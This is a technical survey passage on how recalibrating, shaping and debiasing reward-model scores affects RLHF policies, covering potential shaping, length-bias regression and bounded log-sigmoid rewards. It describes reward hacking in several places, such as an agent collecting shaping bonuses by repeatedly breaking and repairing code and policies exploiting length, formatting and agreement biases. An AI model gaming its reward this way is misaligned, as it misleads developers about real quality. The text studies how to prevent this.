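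Best-of-N sampling is the simplest case. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the true reward it achieves depends only on how the scores rank the responses, so a strictly increasing recalibration makes no difference. An isotonic fit can make a difference because it sometimes merges neighbouring scores. If the two best responses become tied, a random tie-break will sometimes return the one that originally scored lower.

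Huang and colleagues used the second method in the table after correcting for length. Direct preference optimisation then needs only the label that marks the winner of each pair. The sizes of the scores would matter if, for example, the developer discarded pairs whose scores differed by less than one point, because halving all the scores would then remove more pairs.

Adding a constant C to every score for a prompt leaves the best policy under a KL penalty unchanged. It multiplies every factor e^(r/β) in the formula for that policy by e^(C/β), which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If a correction doubles the scores for medical questions only, the policy will move further from the reference policy on those questions than on others, as if β were smaller for them.

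Suppose a reward model is overconfident, so that responses with a two-point lead win 73% of comparisons instead of the 88% that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Halving every score fixes this, because the formula gives 73% for a one-point lead. Halving doesn't change which response scores highest, so it has no effect on best-of-N sampling. In training with a KL penalty, it has the same effect as doubling β, which the developer could have done without collecting calibration data, although the data give a reason for choosing that value.

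GRPO draws a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely. Adding a constant to the scores moves the average by the same amount, and multiplying them by a positive constant multiplies the standard deviation by the same factor, so both changes cancel. Without the division, only the added constant would cancel. The scale can also matter if the trainer subtracts the KL penalty from the scores before normalising them, since scaling up the reward then makes the penalty smaller relative to it.

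### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards of 1, 2 and 4, the reference policy gives each a probability of one-third, and β is 1. The factors e¹, e² and e⁴ are about 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6. Dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities under the best policy.

| Change to the scores | Scores used | Probabilities with the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
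| None | 1, 2, 4 | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 |
| Add 10 | 11, 12, 14 | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 |
| Halve | 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.14, 0.23, 0.63 |
| Take the natural logarithm | 0, 0.69, 1.39 | 0.14, 0.29, 0.57 |

Best-of-four sampling from the same reference policy would return the third response about 80% of the time, the second 19% and the first 1%. These figures apply to every row of the table because the responses are ranked in the same order in each.

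GRPO would treat the first three rows alike but not the last. With scores of 1, 2 and 4, the average is 2.33, so the second response is below average and training makes it less likely. Taking the logarithm makes the second score equal the average, so training no longer pushes that response in either direction. Another monotone transformation could put it above the average, so that training would make it more likely.

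Suppose the true rewards are 1, 3 and 2, so the second response is the best. No monotone transformation can rank it first, because the learned reward scores the third response higher and the transformation preserves that order. Best-of-N sampling will still return the third response whenever both are available. With a KL penalty and this reference policy, the third response will always be more likely than the second.

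A monotone transformation can still reduce the damage. With the original scores, the trained policy has an average true reward of about 2.07, barely above the reference policy's 2. If the developer changes the scores from 1, 2 and 4 to 0, 5 and 5.1, the probabilities become roughly 0.003, 0.47 and 0.52. The policy then rarely gives the worst response and chooses the other two almost equally often, which raises the average true reward to 2.47. No monotone transformation can raise it above 2.5 here, because the second response can never become more likely than the third. A correction that reorders the responses could bring the average close to 3.

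Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out that the result of any non-linear transformation depends on the constant added to the reward, which preference data do not determine. For example, a reward model that scores three responses 11, 12 and 14 leads to the same policy as one that scores them 1, 2 and 4. After taking logarithms of the scores, the first model gives probabilities of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.38, and the second gives 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57. Wang and colleagues remove this dependence by subtracting the score of a chosen reference response to the same prompt before they apply their transformation.

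### When the outcome depends on chance

A change that keeps rewards in the same order can still change the policy when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coding agent can make a small fix that is sure to earn a reward of 2, or attempt a rewrite that has an even chance of earning 3.5 or nothing. The rewrite earns 1.75 on average, so the small fix is better. Squaring the rewards preserves their order, but the fix now earns 4 and the rewrite averages 6.125. An agent trained to maximise average reward would switch to the rewrite.

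The reason is that squaring changes the chance of success needed to make the rewrite worth attempting. With the original rewards, that chance must be above 2/3.5, or 57%. With the squared rewards, it need only be above 4/12.25, or 33%. To leave every choice of this kind unchanged, a transformation must preserve the break-even chance for any three outcomes, and therefore the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Only positive affine transformations do so. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) take this result from von Neumann and Morgenstern's classic utility theory in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

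Chance plays no part when a reward model scores a single answer from its text. If the policy could choose its response to each prompt independently, it would maximise average reward by always giving the highest-scoring one, and any monotone transformation would leave that response on top. But a real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, so improving on some prompts can make it worse on others. Suppose, using the numbers from the gamble, that one version scores 2 on every prompt and another scores 3.5 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The first has the higher average score, but the second has the higher average squared score. Squaring the reward can therefore change which version ranks higher, even when a developer is only comparing finished checkpoints.

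Adding up rewards over several steps can also cause a reversal, even if nothing is uncertain. Two steps that earn 2 each total more than two steps that earn 0 and 3.5. If the trainer squares the reward at every step, the totals become 8 and 12.25.

For these decisions the developer needs to know how large the gaps between rewards should be, which the order of the responses doesn't determine. The Bradley–Terry model infers the gaps from how often people choose one response over another. Skalse and colleagues note that this works only because people's choices are noisy. If annotators always picked the response with the higher true reward, a slightly better response and a much better one would each be chosen over the same alternative 100% of the time, and the data would show only the order. The inferred gaps also depend heavily on the assumed form of the noise, and the theory assumes unlimited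 data. A reward model can therefore order responses correctly and still evaluate gambles poorly.

### Potential shaping

An agent rewarded only at the end of a long task gets little guidance along the way, so trainers sometimes add rewards for intermediate progress. This is called reward shaping, and it can easily go wrong. If a coding agent gets a bonus of 1 whenever a program goes from failing its tests to passing them, it can collect the bonus repeatedly by breaking and repairing the program.

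Even adding a constant to the reward can change the best policy if the trainer adds it at every step. Suppose an agent can finish a task in two steps for a total reward of 3, or in six steps for a total of 2. An extra point per step changes the totals to 5 and 8, which favours the slower method because it receives the extra point six times instead of twice. Adding the same constant once to each total would not change which method is better.

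Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of shaping that avoids such problems. The trainer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s the agent can be in. For a move from state s to state s′, the new reward is

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

R is the old reward, and γ is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. In the coding example, let the potential be 0 when the tests fail and 1 when they pass, with γ = 0.9. Repairing the program adds 0.9 to the reward, and breaking it subtracts 1. Starting from a failing program, a repair followed by a break adds 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0, so repeating the cycle adds no extra reward.

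The same cancellation happens on any path. Over three steps, the added rewards sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The intermediate potentials cancel. The term for the last state shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, and it is exactly zero if the task has ended, because a final state must have a potential of 0. The return of every complete run from s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀). The average return of every policy changes by the same amount, which depends only on where the runs start, so the policies keep their ranking.

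Answering a prompt can be treated as a single-step task that starts with the prompt and ends when the policy gives its response. Potential shaping then subtracts Φ(prompt) from the score of every response, which is the per-prompt constant that cancelled in the KL formula. A length penalty can't take this form, because if a trainer used a potential that fell by a fixed amount with each word (and γ = 1), the last step would return everything deducted so far.

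Potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant are the only changes that are safe without knowing the environment. Ng and colleagues showed that any other change may lead to a worse policy under the original reward, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. They also traced some well-known faults in shaping to bonuses that were not based on a potential.

Shaping can still affect the course of training. Many learning methods keep an estimate, called a Q-value, of the total future reward from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a learner with potential shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q-values include the potential. A good potential therefore helps in the same way as good initial estimates. If training stops early, the developer may get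 a different policy than the unshaped reward would have produced, even though both rewards have the same optimum.

### Exact conditions for a known environment

Skalse and colleagues worked out exactly which reward changes leave the policy unchanged in a particular environment. These include more than the two that do so in every environment. The researchers assume a finite number of states and actions, an agent that always knows its current state, and a discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. When a task ends, they treat the agent as staying in its final state forever with no further reward.

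Their first result concerns optimal policies, which earn the highest possible average reward. A new reward R′ has the same optimal policies as the old one exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

average of [R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality for the actions that were optimal under the old reward and for no others. The average is over the states s′ that may follow. Ψ(s) is the most that the agent can earn from s onwards under the new reward. The condition therefore says that the old best actions must still achieve this maximum and all other actions must fall short of it, by any amount.

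In the three-response example, the condition requires only that the third response keeps the highest score. The scores can change from 1, 2 and 4 to 2, 1 and 4, even though that change isn't monotone. This freedom is useful only if training finds an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues note that practical algorithms often don't, and that it may then be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies.

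A second result covers Boltzmann policies, which choose better actions more often but give every action some probability. The probability of action a in state s is proportional to e^(A(s,a)/β), where A(s,a) is the advantage, which is the total reward from taking a and then acting optimally, minus the total from acting optimally throughout. (Skalse and colleagues write β for the inverse of this β.) For a fixed β, a change to the reward leaves the Boltzmann policy the same only if it is potential shaping, a shift of reward between the possible results of an action that keeps their average the same, or a combination of the two. Doubling the reward changes the policy because it doubles every advantage, which makes the best actions more likely.

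The same conditions apply to policies that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus for randomness, and to policies trained with a KL penalty, provided that the reference policy π₀ gives every action some probability. The KL penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus of strength β plus a fixed extra reward of β log π₀, and adding a fixed reward doesn't affect which changes leave the policy unchanged. Many corrections that wouldn't change an optimal policy therefore do change a policy trained with a KL penalty, because its probabilities depend on the differences in value between all the actions, not just on which action is best.

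### When the environment changes

Moving reward between the possible results of an action is harmless only while their probabilities stay the same. Suppose a coding agent's rewrite succeeds half the time in the training environment. The original reward is 4 for success and 0 for failure, and a correction changes these to 3 and 1. The average is 2 either way, so training produces the same policy. The developer then moves the agent to an easier environment, where rewrites succeed 90% of the time. A rewrite now earns an average of 3.6 under the original reward and 2.8 under the corrected one. If a safe alternative always earns 3, the rewrite is the better choice under the original reward and the alternative is better under the corrected one.

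The disagreement can be arbitrarily large. Rewards of −13 for success and 17 for failure also average 2 when success and failure are equally likely, but they make the rewrite worth −10 in the easier environment. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever an action's possible results have different probabilities in the two environments, one can construct a reward that is equivalent to the original in the first environment and gives the action any chosen average reward in the second. The proof amounts to solving two equations, one for the average in each environment, and the different probabilities guarantee a solution. A developer who checks a corrected reward only by the policy it produces in a simulator therefore has no guarantee about the policy it would produce if training continued in the real environment.

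This result applies only when the reward depends on what happens after the action. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some earlier analyses let the reward depend only on the state, or on the state and the action, and so missed this part of the problem. Such a reward is the same for every outcome of an action in a given state, so it cannot be shifted between outcomes. A reward model that scores a chat answer from the prompt and the text alone therefore avoids the difficulty, but one that scores a coding agent by whether the tests pass does not.

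## Subtracting a measured bias such as length

A correction that uses each answer's length as well as its score adds information, as dawn humidity did in the rain example. It can therefore rank a better short answer above a padded one that had scored higher, which no monotone transformation of the score can do. Length is the most studied bias of this kind. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which rewarding length alone reproduced most of the gains that RLHF had achieved with existing reward models.

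### Estimating the bias from the scores

Huang and colleagues assume that a reward score is a sum:

score = quality + bias(length).

To estimate the second term and remove it, they

1. collect a large batch of responses that the reward model has already scored, and record each one's length in characters;
2. estimate the average score of responses at each length;
3. subtract that average from each response's score.

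The simplest estimate for a response of 1,000 characters is the average score of responses within a fixed distance of that length. But a narrow band may contain too few responses, and a wide one mixes lengths with different biases. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer locally weighted regression. For each length, it takes the responses nearest in length (by default, a third of the batch), gives the closest ones the most weight and fits a straight line to their scores. The line's value at that length is the estimate. Repeating this at every length produces a curve. The procedure then refits the curve several times, giving less weight to responses with scores far from it. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one ordinary processor, and the reward model needs no retraining.

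Suppose responses of about 800 characters score an average of 1.0, and responses of about 2,000 characters score an average of 2.5. For one prompt, an 800-character answer scores 1.8 and a 2,000-character answer scores 2.6. The long answer leads by 0.8, which gives it a 69% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. Subtracting the average for each length leaves the short answer with 0.8 and the long one with 0.1, and the long answer's chance falls to 33%.

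A rule that uses only the score could not do this without causing errors elsewhere. For another prompt, the short answer might score 2.6 and the long one 1.8. A rule that swapped those two scores would reverse the first pair as intended, but it would also reverse the second. Subtracting the length averages gives the second pair 1.6 and −0.7, so the short answer stays ahead.

The method relies on the strong assumption that average true quality is the same at every length, although a particular long answer can still be better than a particular short one. Huang and colleagues also assume that the batch has enough responses near every length, and that the bias changes gradually with length.

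The method compares scores only with lengths and uses no human judgements, so the data cannot show whether scores rise with length because of bias or because longer responses are better. It relies on the quality assumption to settle this, where a weather correction would use observations.

### What the correction gained

RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, across 2,985 prompts. The regression raised this score by an average of 2.93 points across 33 reward models. The paper's headline gain of 3.11 points is for a variant that first subtracts a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character. The penalty alone raised the score by 2.18 points. In theory, adding the penalty to the regression should change nothing, because the locally fitted lines absorb any straight-line trend. The extra 0.18 points probably come from an implementation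 detail. Some reward models got worse, but none lost much more than a point with either variant.

RewardBench is a favourable test for a length correction, because always choosing the shorter response scores 60% on it and 90% on its "Chat Hard" category. Huang and colleagues also tried subtracting more or less than the estimated bias, and got the best average result by subtracting 1.4 times the estimate. Subtracting that much overcorrects, so answers gain reward for being short, which helps on this benchmark but might not on others.

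Huang and colleagues used eight reward models with a strong length bias to rank 184 language models by their answers to 805 instructions. They compared these rankings with two from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. One Arena ranking used the votes as cast, and the other adjusted them statistically for length. The regression brought all eight reward models' rankings closer to the adjusted Arena ranking, but only six closer to the unadjusted one. For one reward model, the rank correlation with the unadjusted ranking fell from 0.87 to 0.82. The voters may have a length bias of their own, so this drop doesn't show that the correction was wrong. But part of the improvement is only an improvement if length should not count.

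The correction made the rankings harder to manipulate. Huang and colleagues asked the same language models to answer normally, in as much detail as possible, and as concisely as possible. After the correction, a measure of how much their win rates varied fell from 21–38% to 9–12%.

The last experiment, the preference training mentioned in the first section, used two language models and two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. The table gives the trained models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model.

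| Language model and reward model | Before training | Original scores | Fixed length penalty | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 23.9% | 41.8% | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 23.9% | 41.0% | 48.4% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 47.0% | 62.8% | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 47.0% | 63.2% | 66.3% | 70.5% |

Compared with the original scores, the regression added about 9.5 points for Llama 3 and 7 points for Gemma 2. The fixed penalty achieved roughly 80% of that gain for Llama 3 and between 40% and 70% for Gemma 2. The regression's clearer advantage is that it adapts to each reward model's scale. One reward model in the ranking experiment gives scores that span hundreds of points, so subtracting 0.001 per character made no difference.

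GPT-4 also tends to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval 2 corrects these win rates with a regression that estimates what they would be if length played no part. The training signal and the test therefore both treat the effect of length as bias, and if correcting the reward removed quality that came with length, the test could easily miss it.

The average score on eight other benchmarks, including mathematics and general knowledge, is better evidence. In all four pairings, training with the regression-corrected reward scores gave a higher average than training with the original ones, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Preference training still lowered this average in every case, so the correction mostly reduced the loss. Gemma 2 trained with GRM fell from 63.7 to 55.3 with the original reward scores and to 58.3 with the corrected ones.

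### When length goes with quality

The average score at a given length includes the average quality at that length as well as the bias. Subtracting it therefore leaves

corrected score = quality − average quality at that length.

If average quality is the same at every length, subtracting the average reward for a response's length puts responses in the right order. If not, the correction removes real differences in quality. Suppose the reward model has no bias and the prompts ask for detailed explanations, with true quality averaging 1 for short answers and 2 for long ones. A short answer with a quality of 1.5 gets a corrected score of 0.5, while a long one with a quality of 2.2 gets only 0.2, so the worse answer scores higher.

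Subtracting the average score at each length can also remove real differences in quality when long answers are worse. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examines a scoring model on 16,384 sampled answers. Accuracy was 92% for the shortest tenth of the answers and 14% for those at the length limit, so most of the drop in average score, from 0.88 to 0.13, reflected a real difference. Subtracting those averages would turn a short answer's 0.95 into 0.07 and a maximum-length answer's 0.25 into 0.12, ranking the long answer higher. In four training runs with increasingly strong corrections, the policy's answers became 35% shorter with no correction and 34% longer with the full one.

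Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality assumption can fail, for instance when every prompt asks for a concise answer. They suggest multiplying the estimated bias by a constant before subtracting it, so that a developer can remove only part of the trend. But the developer must then know how much of the trend reflects quality, and the same constant applies to a request for a proof and a request for a date.

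Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, let the correction depend on the prompt. They retrain the reward model to produce a quality score, a length score and a weight that depends only on the prompt, and then combine them:

final score = quality score + weight(prompt) × length score.

They compared this with two methods that remove the effect of length equally for all prompts, one by balancing the training data and the other by discarding a separate length score. Both also retrain the reward model. The test data were human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions.

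| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62% | 19% | 64% |
| Balanced data | 59% | 44% | 37% |
| Separate length score discarded | 58% | 45% | 39% |
| Prompt-dependent weight | 63% | 30% | 47% |

Removing the effect of length everywhere more than doubled the errors on pairs in which people chose the longer answer, and overall accuracy fell. The prompt-dependent version avoided that loss, but on two other base models it was slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model. The comparisons also cannot show whether people chose a longer answer because it was better or because its length impressed them, so a method that reproduces their choices may also reproduce any bias toward length.

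After reinforcement learning, Bu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each policy with one trained on the ordinary reward model. The policy trained with the prompt-dependent weight won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, while the policies from the other two methods lost more often than they won. It also wrote longer answers than those two, which would have helped it if GPT-4o favours longer answers.

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) train a small neural network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. In their data, the predicted score rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens (word fragments), then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token cannot match that curve. They then retrain the reward model to agree with human comparisons while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve,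 updating the curve and the model in turn. Huang and colleagues' regression can also follow a bend because it is linear only within each neighbourhood, although Zhao and colleagues class it with methods that assume a linear bias. The more important difference between the two methods is that Zhao and colleagues retrain the reward model, which can change how it scores two answers of the same length.

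For a reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B, this raised accuracy from 57% to 66% on pairs where people chose the shorter answer and lowered it from 81% to 74% on the other pairs. Overall accuracy barely changed. A policy trained on its labels wrote answers about a third shorter, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 58.6% to 62.2%. Zhao and colleagues did not compare their method directly with the regression, and they acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer longer answers to some questions.

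### When a shift between prompts matters

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes neither best-of-N selection nor the best policy under a KL penalty. But such constants can distort a correction that pools responses from many prompts, as the length regression does.

Suppose an essay prompt has answers of 900 and 1,100 words that both score 6, and a factual prompt has answers of 90 and 110 words that both score 2. Length doesn't affect the score within either prompt, and the gap between 6 and 2 may be an arbitrary constant that the preference data never determined. A straight line fitted to all four answers still rises by about 0.43 points per 100 words. Subtracting this trend from the scores puts the longer essay about 0.9 points behind the shorter one, so the correction introduces a bias against longer answers. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before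 fitting the line would avoid this.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Reward Bias Substitution*, where they tested the regression on five reward models in best-of-N sampling. On the AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between reward and length, with all responses pooled, fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. On GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, all five ended up favouring longer answers. One likely reason is that harder problems get longer answers and lower scores, so the pooled curve slopes downwards and subtracting it rewards length.

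The effect on the selected answers was mixed. The length-controlled win rate fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and GSM8K accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one reward model. The researchers object that the regression removes a trend across all prompts, while best-of-N compares answers to a single prompt. Some of them had developed a rival correction, but the objection follows from how the regression works.

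A constant added to all of a prompt's scores also matters if a developer keeps only responses that score above a fixed threshold, because it determines which prompts have any responses left. In reinforcement learning, the constant can add noise to the updates.

The constant that a reward model adds for each prompt can also affect the scores of individual responses, according to Wang, Shi and colleagues in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model reads the prompt and the response together. If every prompt for a technical article in the training data comes with technical articles, and every prompt for an advertisement comes with advertisements, the model can attach a prompt's constant to the format of the response. This error doesn't show up in the comparisons, because both responses in each pair have the same format. But if the constant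 for technical articles is higher, the policy can later receive it by writing a technical article in reply to a request for an advertisement.

Wang, Shi and colleagues give an example in which the prompt asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model gave a technical article −3.01 and an advertisement −3.15. They trained another reward model with an extra output that predicts a prompt's average score from the prompt alone, and penalized it for scores far from that prediction. This model gave the article −5.76 and the advertisement −4.19, correctly ranking the advertisement higher.

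Before reinforcement learning, they also subtract the predicted average from each score. That step cannot have changed the order, because both responses answer the same prompt, so the improvement must have come from retraining the reward model with the extra penalty.

The prompt correction alone gave uneven results. It lowered the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench's ordinary chat category from 90% to 74%. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, the policy trained with this correction scored 2.98, compared with 3.09 for ordinary RLHF. Correcting for both length and prompt format gave a score of 3.67.

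### Biases that nobody has measured

A developer can subtract any bias that can be measured as a number. Huang and colleagues also counted the headings, lists and bold phrases in each response, since reward models often favour heavy formatting. Correcting for that count raised the RewardBench score by 1.86 points on average. Correcting for length and formatting together raised it by 2.58, less than the 2.93 from length alone. Huang and colleagues suggest that the two features overlap, and that their regression wrongly treats a difference in formatting as equivalent to a difference in length.

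Each added feature also spreads the data more thinly. Dividing RewardBench's 5,970 responses into ten length bands leaves about 600 in each. Ten bands for each of five features give 100,000 combinations, so most contain no responses. The number of possible settings grows similarly for methods that alter the reward model's internal activations. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects five biases by adjusting selected neurons, which required choosing among 16,807 combinations of strengths.

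Some biases have no convenient measure. Agreement with the user, for example, is a fault only when the user is wrong. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions that each model could answer correctly. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured agreeing with it 24% to 63% of the time. They tried to remove the pattern of activations associated with agreement, but could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing helpful agreement or causing other problems. They also found two biases that earlier work on reward models had not described, towards answers in certain positions in a list and towards the writing styles of particular language models.

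Removing a known bias can make an unmeasured one worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with GRPO and subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward for each token. At the highest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty changed neither. A plausible explanation is that caveats add length and reward models already tend to give them lower scores, so training removes them first.

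That experiment applied a crude penalty to a reward model that, according to Fein and colleagues, already scored wordy mathematics answers too low. A fitted correction might have done less harm. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would still have considered the result a success. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing reward bias and found that none reported enough about other biases to rule out such a shift.

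*BiasReducer* (2026) notes that methods that edit a reward model without retraining it usually need someone to name the bias in advance. Automated searches can help identify biases. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, for patterns that separate preferred from rejected responses. Without being told what to look for, it found length, formatting and apologetic refusals. It also found that, on mathematics questions, a teacherly opening phrase predicted the preferred answer better than correctness did.

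*RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses and narrowed them down to six likely biases. It then fine-tuned the reward model on data designed to counter those biases, which improved the model's results on two tests of bias. This method can only find biases that affect the responses it examines, and 50 pairs may not include the kind of answer that a policy learns to produce later in training.

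## Bounded and saturating reward scales

A developer who cannot measure a reward model's biases can still limit how much the policy gains by exploiting them. The usual method is to put the scores on a scale that flattens towards the top, so that an extra point raises the reward a lot for a mediocre response and very little for one that already scores well. This transformation is monotone, so it keeps the responses to a prompt in the same order, but it can still change a policy trained with a KL penalty.

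### The log-sigmoid reward

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues derive one such scale from a definition of what training should achieve. They suppose that every response is either good or not, and that the ideal policy produces the same responses as the reference policy, but only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, this policy multiplies each response's old probability by the chance that the response is good. Adding an exponent to control the strength of the effect gives

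π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × P(good | y)^(1/β).

Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy for a reward u is proportional to π₀(y) × e^(u(y)/β), where π₀ is the reference policy. If u(y) = log P(good | y), the best policy is proportional to π₀(y) × P(good | y)^(1/β).

To get this probability from a reward model, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues count a response as good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of that is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference response's score. The reward is therefore

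u = log σ(r − r_ref).

Far below the reference, an extra point of raw score adds almost a full point to u. Going from three points above the reference to four adds only 0.03, and u never rises above zero.

Suppose people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, and β is 1. The raw scores differ by 2.3 points, so training on them multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by 10. With the log-sigmoid reward, the factor is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. A reward model probably can't tell these responses apart reliably, so the smaller factor is safer.

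If the reference score is too low, the reward flattens while responses are still poor. If it is too high, the scale is almost a straight line and barely changes the reward. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. For helpfulness, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt.

They tested the method on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using Anthropic's public datasets of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. At every KL distance from the starting model, policies trained on the log-sigmoid reward beat policies trained on the raw one, according to both a larger reward model and a larger PaLM 2 model. Comparing policies at equal distances matters because shrinking the gaps between rewards acts partly like raising β, and a comparison at a single β could not separate that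 from the effect of the curve's shape.

The policies trained on the log-sigmoid reward also relied less on two shortcuts: formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference score of zero for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward.

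### Adding rewards for several properties

Developers often train separate reward models for properties such as helpfulness and harmlessness, then add their scores. With raw scores, a very high score on one property can make up for a failure on the other. In an example from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, people would prefer response A to a reference response 90% of the time on each property. They would prefer response B to the reference 99% of the time on one property, say helpfulness, but only 45% on harmlessness.

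| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A, raw score minus reference | 2.20 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| Response B, raw score minus reference | 4.60 | −0.20 | 4.39 |
| Response A, log-sigmoid | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.21 |
| Response B, log-sigmoid | −0.01 | −0.80 | −0.81 |

The raw sums are equal, so training on them would leave the odds between the two responses unchanged. The log-sigmoid sum is higher for A, so training on it with β = 1 would multiply the odds of A over the other response by about 1.8.

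This happens because adding the logarithms of probabilities corresponds to multiplying the probabilities. If the judgements of the two properties are independent for a given response, the chance that the response is good on both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for A and 0.99 × 0.45 ≈ 0.45 for B. The log-sigmoid sum is the logarithm of this chance, so training on it favours responses that are good on every property.

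The independence assumption can fail. If the same factual error would make people reject response A on both counts, its chance of being good on both is closer to 0.9 than to 0.81.

Each log-sigmoid reward preserves the order of responses on its own property, but the sum can change the overall order. If B's figures were 99.5% and 40%, the raw sum would rank B first (4.89 against 4.39), while the log-sigmoid sum would still rank A first. Summing log-sigmoid rewards can therefore change which response best-of-N sampling selects. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues drew up to 191 responses per prompt and counted a win when the selected response beat the starting model's median on both properties. Selecting by the log-sigmoid sum produced more wins than selecting by the best weighted average of raw scores.

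Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed a similar curve from economics. They transformed only the harmlessness score, doubling it when it was below zero and taking the logarithm of one plus the score when it was above. They then trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on the sum of the transformed score and the helpfulness score. With a larger Gemma model as judge and ties excluded, the resulting model beat one trained on the plain sum 75% of the time on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. In this experiment, the steeper penalty for bad responses mattered more than the flatter reward for good ones, since removing the doubling badly reduced helpfulness while removing the logarithm made only a small difference.

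### Preference as Reward

The log-sigmoid reward has a ceiling but no floor, so a very bad response can still receive an extreme score. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use

u = σ(r − r_ref),

which always lies between 0 and 1. It is the Bradley–Terry probability that people would prefer the policy's response to the reference response, so they call the method Preference as Reward. By default they draw ten reference responses to each prompt from the starting model and average the ten probabilities, but one reference worked about as well.

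| Raw score minus reference | Log-sigmoid | Preference as Reward |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.02 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.98 |

A response that scores the same as the reference gains 0.23 in reward from an extra point of raw score, while one already four points ahead gains 0.01. The policy therefore has little to gain from pushing high scores to extremes, where the reward model is least reliable.

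The sigmoid is just as flat at the bottom, so a response far worse than the reference also gains almost no reward from a small improvement. This does little harm at the start of training, because the policy begins as a copy of the starting model and most of its responses score close to the reference, where the curve is steepest. The sigmoid did much worse when no reference score was subtracted.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to make a bounded reward steep in the middle. Raising a response's reward makes the policy produce it more often, which helps if the response is better than the policy's average and hurts if it is worse. If the reward must lie between 0 and some maximum B, the best choice is to give B to every response above that average and 0 to every response below it. Wang, Lin and colleagues soften this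 step into a sigmoid, because a hard threshold gives all good responses the same reward and small changes in score near it can switch the reward between 0 and B. They assume that the reward model's scores are the user's true preferences, so their argument doesn't show that a sigmoid protects against errors in those scores.
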